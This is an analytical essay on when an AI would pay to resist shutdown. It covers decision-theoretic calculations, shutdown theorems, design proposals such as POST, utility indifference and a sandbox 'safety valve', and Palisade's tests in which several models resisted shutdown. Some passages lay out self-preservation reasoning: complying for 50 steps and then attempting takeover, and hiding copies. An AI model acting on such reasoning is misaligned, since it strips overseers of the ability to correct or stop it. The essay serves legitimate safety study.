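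The same comment points out that some schemers could be bought off with very little, because they gain less and less from additional resources. For the bounded AI described earlier, whose utility is x/(x + 100), a guaranteed 25 units is worth slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of 10,000. An AI that maximized its average number of units would want at least 2,000. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, so that the AI does not have to rely on people's long-term promises.

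### Desperation, secrecy and patience

Defenders of the argument can reply that many AIs will have little to lose. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to routinely replace even moderately misaligned systems, as they do with faulty software. If people are certain to shut down an agent with γ at 0.99 after the current step, it should try to take over even if its chance of success is only slightly above 1 per cent. This is a serious worry about obsolete or distrusted systems, but it concerns a very large chance of shutdown, so it does not support the claim about small ones.

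If an AI can protect itself with almost no risk of discovery, q may be lower than even a very low p. But if finding a hidden copy would lead people to destroy the AI and all its copies, the copy helps only if the chance of discovery in each step is lower than the chance of shutdown that it removes. If that chance of shutdown is one in a million per step, the AI would need to be extraordinarily good at hiding. An AI that relies on secrecy also has reason to prefer quiet measures to violent ones, since a file is usually easier to conceal than an attack on the operators.

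The most troubling reply is that an AI can wait until its odds improve. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 has a 70 per cent chance of taking over now and will have a 99 per cent chance in 50 steps. The table shows each plan's value in steps of reward.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Try now | Wait 50 steps, then try | Never try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| 0.1% | 69.3 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
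| 0.01% | 69.3 | 98.4 | 99.0 |

When the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent, the agent tries to take over immediately because it might be shut down if it waited. At 0.1 per cent, it complies for 50 steps and then tries to take over. At 0.01 per cent, it never tries. A small chance of shutdown can therefore lead to drastic action after a long period in which the AI behaves exactly as its operators want.

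Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people may improve their defences or replace it. If they realize its odds are improving, they have more reason to shut it down early, which raises p and makes waiting less attractive.

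## Using the theorems about shutdown

The calculations so far concern an agent that maximizes expected utility. Several theorems about shutdown use more general assumptions, and some people cite them as evidence that advanced AIs would be hard to switch off. To support the claim that even a small chance of shutdown justifies drastic precautions, a theorem would have to apply to an agent that must give something up, or run a risk, to avoid a shutdown that probably won't happen.

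### Thornley's First Theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his First Theorem, the agent has three possible actions:

- Leave: the agent doesn't touch the button, and humans press it at the next step with probability *g*.
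- Prevent: the agent tries to stop them, which lowers the probability to *f*.
- Cause: the agent tries to bring the pressing about, which raises the probability to *h*.

All three probabilities are the agent's own estimates. In the notation of the break-even condition, g is p and f is q.

Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
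- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B to a lower one, and the reverse also holds.

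An agent can meet the conditions on this list without maximizing expected utility or even being able to rank every pair of outcomes, so the theorem covers more than the chess robot and similar agents.

The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that would rather keep running. If nobody presses the button, the agent's future is the same whichever action it chose, except for whether it tampered, which it doesn't care about. The same is true if somebody presses it. The three actions therefore offer the same two prospects with different probabilities. If Leave gives the agent a 99 per cent chance of staying on and Prevent gives it 99.5 per cent, it prefers Prevent by the last condition on the list. By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down chooses Cause.

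The gap between g and f can be as small as you like. If Prevent lowers the chance of shutdown from one in a million to one in two million, the agent still reliably chooses it, so the claim about tiny chances is true in this setting. For a robot with 1,000 games ahead of it, that reduction is worth 0.0005 games on average, and the robot chooses Prevent because it gives up nothing by doing so.

Thornley's assumptions set C to zero. His three actions change only the chance that someone presses the button and have no effect on what happens afterwards, so Prevent can't use up time or energy that the agent needs later. His condition about tampering rules out any reluctance to tamper.

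The setting also defines q as less than p. The robot described earlier rewired its off switch and raised its chance of shutdown from 1 to about 2.5 per cent. That action would count as Cause, whatever the robot intended, and an agent that wants to stay on prefers Leave to Cause. The setting excludes delayed reprisals too. If technicians might discover the tampering a week later and cut the power, the agent's future after Prevent would differ from its future after Leave, and the theorem would no longer apply.

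Thorstad's point that an AI may treat a shutdown request as evidence, or care about respecting it, also limits the theorem. An AI that treats the request as evidence may no longer prefer to stay on, and one that cares about respecting the request is not indifferent to tampering.

The First Theorem applies only to agents that have some preference about the button, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents usually will. He imagines an agent that has either a short life or a long one and discovers between zero and five facts in it, which makes 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Among lives of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it can compare the two lives in every pair, and its preferences are transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life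 with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. V will therefore rarely be exactly zero, but it may be negative in some cases, and the theorem does not show how large it is.

### Paying to avoid a certain shutdown

Thornley accepts that it is unrealistic to assume an agent can tamper with the button without taking time away from its goal. His Third Theorem drops this assumption. He represents each step of the agent's life with a number for how much of its goal it achieves, such as the number of facts it discovers. A life of two steps with ten facts in each is then ⟨10, 10⟩, and a life that ends after the first step is ⟨10, shutdown⟩. The agent must be able to rank any two lives, and its preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. It must also be indifferent between lives with the same numbers and the same moment of shutdown.

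The remaining condition is patience. A patient agent will accept less now to get enough more later, and will turn down a little more now if it would lose enough later. Suppose the agent prefers ⟨8, 14⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, because four extra facts later make up for two lost now, and prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 6⟩. The proof then depends on how it ranks ⟨10, 10⟩ against ⟨10, shutdown⟩.

If the AI prefers to keep running, it ranks ⟨8, 14⟩ above ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ above ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By transitivity it prefers ⟨8, 14⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it will accept two fewer facts in the first step to avoid shutdown in the second. If it prefers shutdown, it ranks ⟨10, shutdown⟩ above ⟨10, 10⟩ and therefore above ⟨12, 6⟩, so it will give up two facts to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, it will make either sacrifice.

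An agent with even a little patience will therefore sometimes make a sacrifice to influence the button. A more patient agent will give up more for the same later gain. However, the agent that avoids shutdown in this example discovers 14 facts in the second step instead of 10. The theorem doesn't establish that it would give up two facts just to keep the 10 it was already going to discover.

In his own example, which uses larger numbers, Thornley argues that a useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts in the second step to discovering 50 in the first. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between discovering nothing in the second step and shutting down before it. Then it ranks ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ above ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which it likes as much as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So the agent would give up all 50 facts in the first step to avoid shutting down before the second and discover 101 facts there.

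This is a large sacrifice, but without it the agent will definitely shut down after the first step, and with it the agent will definitely reach the second. In the break-even condition, p is 1, q is 0, V is 101 and C is 50.

Now suppose the chance of shutdown before the second step is only 1 per cent, and that the agent will discover 101 facts in that step if it is still running. An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts loses an expected 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 facts by leaving the button alone, so it would give up only about one fact for perfect protection. It would give up 50 facts only if the chance of shutdown were above 49.5 per cent or, at a 1 per cent chance, if it had more than 5,000 facts at stake. If the chance were one in a million, it would give up about a ten-thousandth of a fact. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5, which is barely patient enough to make Thornley's trade,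 would give up only about half a fact at a 1 per cent chance of shutdown.

Thornley uses the theorem to argue that people can't rely on the effort of tampering to deter a powerful agent from it. For that purpose, it is reasonable to consider a case where shutdown is certain, because operators most need the button to work once they have decided to press it, when p is close to 1. But a conclusion about that moment doesn't carry over to an agent that nobody is planning to switch off.

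### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how many of the goals an agent might have would make it avoid shutdown. Their model has a finite number of states, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that earns the most reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

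Because there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and look at all its rearrangements, which assign the same numbers to the states in different orders. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in a library, in a workshop or shut down, and these states are worth 1, 2 and 3 per step in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best to avoid it in the other four. If there were 999 places to settle besides shutdown, and all the rewards were different, the agent would do best to avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 orders.

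The proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up with one that makes the library best, by swapping the rewards of the two. Reward functions that make shutdown best therefore can't outnumber those that make another destination best, and a third destination generally leaves them in the minority. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man at a moment when going left means dying. He can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere, so not going left is best under most reward functions, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

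Counting how many agents avoid shutdown doesn't measure how much each would give up to stay on. For example, two agents might both get a reward of 101 per step in the library, but when shut down, the first gets 100 per step and the second gets nothing. Each counts once towards the majority that avoids shutdown. To escape a one-off 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the first would accept a permanent loss of at most 0.01 per step, and the second up to 1.01.

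The result about shutdown also concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. A temporary loss doesn't affect that average. An agent would therefore earn nothing for a million years if doing so permanently removed a one-off 1 per cent chance of shutdown, because its long-run average would rise. But a million years is infinitely small compared with an endless future, so this doesn't show that an AI would accept any loss to avoid shutdown. A permanent loss does lower the average, and the agent would comply if resisting left it earning 2 per cent less forever.

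If an agent faces a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step, shutdown is certain eventually. If shutdown is worth nothing, complying has a long-run average of zero, and the agent would accept any temporary loss for perfect protection. But if resisting leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance per step, shutdown is still certain eventually and the average is still zero, so by this measure the agent gains nothing from resisting. Someone who argues that no chance is ever exactly zero therefore can't also rely on this agent's willingness to accept any temporary loss.

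A small inconvenience can even reverse the result of counting options. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route keeps three final destinations within reach, and a second keeps only two of the same three. The first route gives the agent more power, meaning that the agent does better on average across many goals. But it is the best route in only a third of cases, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two destinations the second route also reaches. Shutdown is different because it cuts off every other destination, but the example is relevant to how an agent would avoid shutdown. If a backup is enough to keep the agent running, seizing more power could be a detour.

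Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues informally that such agents would seek nearly all available resources, but calls this speculation. An agent that did so might be acting more for gain than for protection.

### Thorstad's objections and the best reply

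In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that a result about avoiding shutdown does not show that an agent would disempower people. He cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce the agent's options, since it might leave fewer others to interact with.

He then shows how much the count depends on the way the model represents shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If there are 10 places to settle in the outside world and one shutdown state, shutdown is the best destination in one of every 11 orderings of the rewards. If there are 990 states in Dreamland instead, Dreamland contains the best destination in 99 of every 100 orderings. By the logic of the theorem,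 most agents would then go to Dreamland.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. Defenders could also reply that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, and so value them alike. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply, but points out that defenders who make it give up counting states, and the theorem's conclusion about shutdown depends on that counting.

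Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have it stay on. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't mere luck that these values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

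Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The best reply comes from a later paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). It considers an agent that meets a new situation in which one action would shut it down. Many reward functions fit what the agent learned in the states it visited during training equally well, but they assign different rewards to the new states.

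Suppose one of these functions gives the agent a one-time reward of 10 for shutting down and 0.05 for each step it spends in some other new state. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the other state forever is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 1,000 and shutting down worth 0.05, so the agent stays on. Both functions fit the training equally well because the swap affects only states the agent never visited in training. With more such states, there are more swaps that lead the agent away from shutdown.

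*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision-making procedures, including some that are far from optimal. This answers the objection that real systems are rarely optimal. The procedure only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes.

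In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad answers that Krakovna and Kramar treat every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine coming across an unattended albino snake. You may never have been in that situation, but you know enough about theft to walk away, and the many other things you could do to the snake don't make you less likely to do so. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

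He is right that equal likelihood is implausible, but the reply can work with a weaker assumption. Suppose 100 reward functions that avoid shutdown fit the training for every one that favours it. If training made each of the 100 only a tenth as likely as the one, the chance of getting an agent that avoids shutdown would still be about 91 per cent. If training made each a thousandth as likely, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. Deciding between these cases takes evidence about what training does, not just a count of reward functions.

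Krakovna and Kramar's agent chooses between an action that is certain to shut it down and others that aren't, so p equals 1, as in Thornley's example. Even if they are right about what training leaves open, their result bears on whether a trained agent would want to stay on and doesn't show what it would sacrifice to avoid a small chance of shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this often doesn't help to predict behaviour, because in many situations no option clearly brings more power than the others. According to the paper, such results are probably more useful where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. In that position, q may also be close to zero.

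### What each theorem can support

| Result | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's First Theorem | An agent that prefers to stay on will take any reduction in its chance of shutdown, however small, if the reduction is free | That real resistance is free, or that it lowers the chance of shutdown |
| Thornley's Third Theorem | A patient agent will sometimes give up part of its goal now to avoid, or bring about, a certain shutdown later | Any particular sacrifice to escape a 1 per cent chance |
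| Turner and colleagues | Most rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, if the agent is optimal and maximizes average reward | How much the agent would give up, what means it would use, or which goals training will produce |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Training can leave open many reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown in new situations | That all of these are equally likely, or that a small chance of shutdown would justify a large sacrifice |

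Thornley's First Theorem covers tiny chances of shutdown and the Third covers sacrifices, but even together their conditions leave open how much an agent would give up to avoid a tiny chance. An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts it discovers can satisfy all the conditions, and it would give up about one fact to escape a 1 per cent chance of losing 101. Another agent that can satisfy them cares above all about minimizing its chance of shutdown and uses the number of facts only to break ties. It would stop discovering facts altogether to reduce that chance by one in a million. Anyone who cites the theorems to show that a small chance of shutdown justifies drastic precautions has to explain why a real AI would resemble the second agent more than the first. Developers would have little use for the second agent, because it would neglect its work whenever doing so slightly reduced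 its chance of shutdown. Even that agent would leave the shutdown button alone if it thought that tampering would make shutdown more likely.

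## Designing an AI that will not pay to stay on

Designers can try to change an AI so that resisting shutdown is no longer worthwhile. They can make resistance set back its goal, make staying on worth less to it, stop it from acting on the probability that it will be shut down, or make it want to shut down. The hardest case is an AI that can resist with almost no effort or risk.

### Penalties and trained aversion

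The most direct approach is to raise C by training the AI to dislike resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) expects this to be people's second line of defence, after training AIs to do what people want. He gives four reasons why either might fail. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour. The AI may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Nobody can reliably check what it has learned. It may also start working against its trainers partway through training.

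An aversion to resisting shutdown can be too narrow. If the chess robot is trained never to touch its off switch, it may still copy itself to another computer or talk its operators out of using the switch. Developers can't simply list every forbidden act, because what counts as resistance depends partly on what people want. As Thornley points out, an AI that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. An AI with too narrow an aversion would pass every test involving the switch and then protect itself in a way the tests didn't cover.

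An aversion to resisting shutdown can also be too weak. Suppose a robot has 1,000 games at stake and will resist only if doing so saves more than 50 games on average. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent, perfect protection saves only 10 games on average, so the robot complies. Once an operator reaches for the switch, shutdown is almost certain, so protection saves nearly 1,000 games and the robot resists. Tests in which shutdown is unlikely would therefore miss the weakness.

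*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) compares a penalty for violations with a rule under which a violation ends the agent's run and brings it nothing. Under this rule, the agent never prefers a violation, provided that complying brings it something. Designers then don't have to choose a large enough penalty, but they still need a way to detect every violation.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ask how much weight an AI should give to obeying a shutdown command. A fixed weight is enough for a single task if it exceeds anything the AI could gain by disobeying, but gains add up over several tasks. If each task is worth up to 10 points and obeying is worth 25, the AI obeys when one task is at stake but may disobey when three are. No finite weight is large enough for every number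 of tasks. An infinite weight would make the AI useless, because infinity plus 3 points equals infinity plus 8, so the AI could not tell bad work from good.

This argument holds only if the total value of the tasks is unlimited. The bounded AI described earlier, whose utility never reaches 1, would lose more from a penalty of 1 than it could gain by resisting.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* ranking instead, which works like alphabetical order. The AI first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers its tasks only to break ties. They admit that such rankings work poorly under uncertainty. For example, an AI that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They consider "shut down when told" much clearer.

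The AI may still be unsure whether anyone has told it to shut down. If it sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it missed a command, it will put checking again ahead of any amount of useful work. For this AI, a tiny chance does then justify any precaution, although the purpose is to obey rather than to survive.

The model also assumes that the AI cannot influence whether the human issues the command. An AI that always obeyed commands could still get more of its work done by preventing any from arriving, unless its designers counted that as disobedience too. It would stop at once in every test of the command itself, so the failure would show only in how it treated the people and equipment that deliver the command.

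Training may not produce the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the training examples leave out whether a person had asked for shutdown, the AI learns whichever response people preferred more often. An AI trained mostly on examples where people wanted it to stay on would then stay on when told to shut down. They leave the question of how to build a lexicographic AI to future work.

### Paying the AI for shutting down

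*Utility indifference*, an idea that Carey credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, compensates the AI for what it loses in a shutdown. If the robot expects to win 1,000 more games, shutting down also counts as 1,000 wins, so V is zero. The break-even condition then becomes

(1 − q)G > C,

and p drops out. The robot won't give up a single game to avoid shutdown, even a certain one, but it also has no reason to look after its off switch.

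A reward for shutting down can be too large. Carey imagines hard-coding the AI described earlier, which has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error, to shut down if someone tells it to while it is in a particular state. If the AI can't avoid that state, the human gets 1 unit when the AI works properly and nothing when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. If the designers add a very large reward for shutting down, the AI shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and the human gets nothing.

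If the AI receives a reward equal to what it would have earned after reaching that state, small side effects determine whether it accepts shutdown. It will avoid the button if doing so brings a slight gain, and accept shutdown if doing so brings a slight loss. If the switch's parts would help the chess robot win extra games, it would take the switch apart even if the operators had promised never to use it. One could recognize this failure by that behavior, since the robot would be dismantling the switch for its parts and not to prevent shutdown.

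Carey considers a payment that also covers whatever the AI could have gained by avoiding the button. The AI is then exactly indifferent, and nothing determines what it will do. Designers could tell it to defer to a human whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever it could shut down or change the chance of shutdown. It would then ask the human about nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, and Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

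### Making the AI impatient

Saklakov's formulas show that an impatient AI has less to lose from a shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.5, all reward after the present step is worth as much as one step of reward now. The AI would therefore give up at most one step of reward to avoid a certain shutdown after the present step, and at most a hundredth of a step to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it.

The same impatience makes an AI bad at long projects. Suppose it could give up one step's reward now to gain 100 times as much ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI values the later gain at about a tenth of the reward it would give up, so it turns the gain down. Thornley calls this a worrying trade-off between patience and shutdownability.

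An impatient AI is also harder to deter. Suppose stealing something brings a gain now and certain shutdown ten steps later. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 will steal for as little as a hundredth of a step of reward, while an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would need about 90 steps of reward. Operators would see the impatient AI do almost nothing to protect itself but take whatever it can, regardless of the consequences.

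A deadline does less damage to the AI's usefulness. In 2022, Dalrymple proposed giving an AI goals that cover only a limited period, so that it prefers to shut down when the period ends. Within that period, the AI can be as patient as the work requires. V shrinks as the deadline approaches, but until then the AI still has something to lose if it is shut down early.

Neither method removes the AI's reason to resist shutdown. As long as the AI cares at all about what happens after the current step, V is above zero, and it will take any protection against shutdown that has no downside.

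### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A *trajectory* is a possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent with POST prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

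Suppose the agent prefers discovering 101 facts in a long run to discovering 100 in a long run, but has no preference between either of these and discovering 50 in a short run. We can't represent this pattern by giving each outcome a single number, because the two long runs need different numbers and the short run would have to equal both. Thornley's Second Theorem doesn't apply to this pattern either, because it assumes that the agent can compare the short run with the long one in every pair. Unlike ordinary indifference, which disappears as soon as one option improves slightly, this lack of preference survives improvements of any size.

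Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions together imply what he calls *Neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. Under a stronger version, the agent roughly maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment.

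For example, suppose an agent scores 10 in a short run and 100 in a long one, and the two are equally likely. It could make the long run 90 per cent likely by giving up 2 points whichever run occurs.

| | Score if the run is short | Score if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Pay for a longer run | 8 | 98 | 90% | 89 |

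An ordinary maximizer pays to stay on, because 89 is more than 55. A neutral agent doesn't, because paying lowers its score for any given length of run. It would still refuse if the long run were worth a billion, so large stakes can't outweigh its neutrality the way they can outweigh a fixed penalty.

The result covers only cases where protection from shutdown lowers the agent's score. If the second option removed no points, the agent would have no preference between the two. If it added 2 points at each length instead of removing them, the agent would take it and become harder to shut down as a side effect. A neutral agent would also have a reason to seize computers if doing so produced more paperclips at every length, although Thornley claims that POST keeps agents shutdownable even if all they want is more paperclips.

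Thornley thinks POST is easier to teach than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because trainers can readily observe how long a run lasts but can't always tell what counts as resistance. An agent trained to satisfy POST may accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had free, and it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

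### What the training achieved

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on small grid maps where an agent collects coins before it shuts down. In one map, shutdown comes after two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays it by one. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 if it doesn't press the button, or a coin worth 4 if it does. The trainers run the agent through the same map 32 times. Each coin counts as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and the reward shrinks when the agent repeats a run length. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting the best coin available.

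The researchers score randomness from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an even split. On new maps, agents trained in two standard ways scored 0.75 and 0.77. An agent scoring 0.75 picks one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time. The training therefore did not make the agents neutral, but they were much less one-sided than agents with an ordinary reward, which strongly favoured one length.

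Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs. They then tested the models on a kind of choice that was not in the training, in which a model could accept a lower score at every run length to make a longer run more likely. The average probability of making this trade fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. For each model, the trade was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1 per cent afterwards.

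These results show that the training carries over to a new kind of choice, but according to the theory, a neutral agent *never* pays. If Qwen had an independent 30 per cent chance of paying at each opportunity, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of paying at least once in ten opportunities. The models were also only answering short written questions and did not control anything that could keep them running.

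When the trained Qwen could make a longer run more likely without penalty, it was close to indifferent. When doing so also improved the score at each length, Qwen favoured it. The theory predicts both results. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score, so it had learned something closer to a general tendency not to interfere.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and he includes earlier work on same-length training among them. Cullen and colleagues had already reported results that seem to favour their method. On new maps, their agents collected about 74 per cent of the coins available at the length they chose, 11 or 18 per cent better than agents with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better on the training maps, so the random choices may have helped by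 keeping the other agents from learning those maps too closely.

But this measure compares what an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. In the map above, an agent that splits its runs evenly between short and long and always gets the best coin collects 3 on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 4. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, although the first collects a quarter less. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and adopt it because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

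The loss may be smaller outside such maps. An AI at work can seldom choose exactly when it shuts down, and Thornley argues that an agent that ignores its chances of running for different lengths of time can still plan and pursue goals well. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this claim. Some loss seems unavoidable. A neutral robot won't pay for a lightning rod if lightning can only shut it down, though it has an ordinary reason to buy one if lightning might also damage it and leave it running.

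### Giving the AI the goal of shutting down

Conitzer proposes making V negative, so that the AI's main goal is to shut itself down and its secondary goal is to do the work people want from it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an AI that simply wants to shut down is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Conitzer would therefore make shutdown difficult enough that only a dangerously capable AI could manage it. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

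The AI would run inside two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one within the other, with the shutdown button between them. The builders would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could use it to escape the inner sandbox and reach the button. For example, an AI that gained unrestricted access to the internet could shut itself down by visiting a particular website. To catch an AI that could manipulate people, the builders might set puzzles about what people are thinking, and solving them would open the inner sandbox.

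Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

- Some lower level of ability is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People will test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

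He calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much could go wrong. Companies might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work. An AI previously trained to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. The valve could also fail without anyone noticing, because operators can't tell just from an AI staying in the inner sandbox whether it is unable to leave or unwilling.

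The original argument also applies to an AI that wants to shut down, since it has a reason to remove any remaining chance that it will stay on. Conitzer mentions an AI that blows up the world to shut itself down, and one that first creates other powerful AIs to make sure its shutdown has succeeded. He would therefore have the goal require the AI to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but such a goal is again hard to specify precisely.

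An AI might also waste its time trying to escape. Conitzer thinks designers can make it soon do better by giving up and working, depending on how they weigh shutdown against work. If shutdown is worth 1,000 units and a step of work is worth 1, the AI should stop trying once its chance of escaping falls below 0.1 per cent per step. If shutdown takes absolute priority, the AI will keep trying forever as long as it has any chance of escaping. Conitzer's other version avoids this by having the designers promise to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job, so that working becomes its best way to reach its goal.

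### When resistance is almost free

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, Perez (2026) finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have no robust solution. The five designs differ most when the AI can protect itself without effort or risk.

| Design | What it changes | If resisting is free | If resisting also brings a slight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
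| Penalty or aversion | Raises C | Complies if the aversion covers the act and is strong enough | The same, but the aversion must be slightly stronger |
| Utility indifference | Sets V to zero | Has no preference | Resists |
| Impatience | Lowers V | Resists | Resists |
| Same-length preferences | Makes the AI ignore changes in its chance of shutdown | Has no preference | Resists |
| Shutdown as the main goal | Makes V negative | Complies | Complies unless the gain is worth more to it than shutdown |

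An AI may be able to create other programs to help with its work. If leaving out an off switch makes these helpers even slightly quicker to build, an indifferent AI will leave it out. Carey similarly points out that utility indifference gives an AI no reason to pass on its own shutdown mechanism. A reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that same-length preferences don't guarantee that helpers can be shut down either. It adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

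Designers can combine the methods, and a weak aversion is far more useful in an AI that is already neutral. Suppose a robot has a million games at stake and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown. Dismantling its switch would lose it no games, would certainly work and would gain it 2 extra games however long it runs. An ordinary maximizer would need an aversion worth more than 10,002 games to leave the switch alone, while a neutral robot would need one worth just over 2. But if resisting meant a takeover that brought a million extra games, even the neutral robot would need an aversion worth more than a million.

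## Testing what current AI models do

Researchers can put AI models in situations where someone is about to switch them off, and many models resist in some of these tests. Whether this supports the claim about small chances of shutdown depends on how likely shutdown was in each test and what the model gave up and risked by resisting.

### The maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an independent research lab, ran the best-known test. They published it in 2025, and Thorstad describes the 2026 journal version in detail. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a short command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they displayed a notice that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later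 problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers explained that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under strengthened wording. The two accounts may describe different conditions, because Palisade also varied where in the prompt the instruction appeared.

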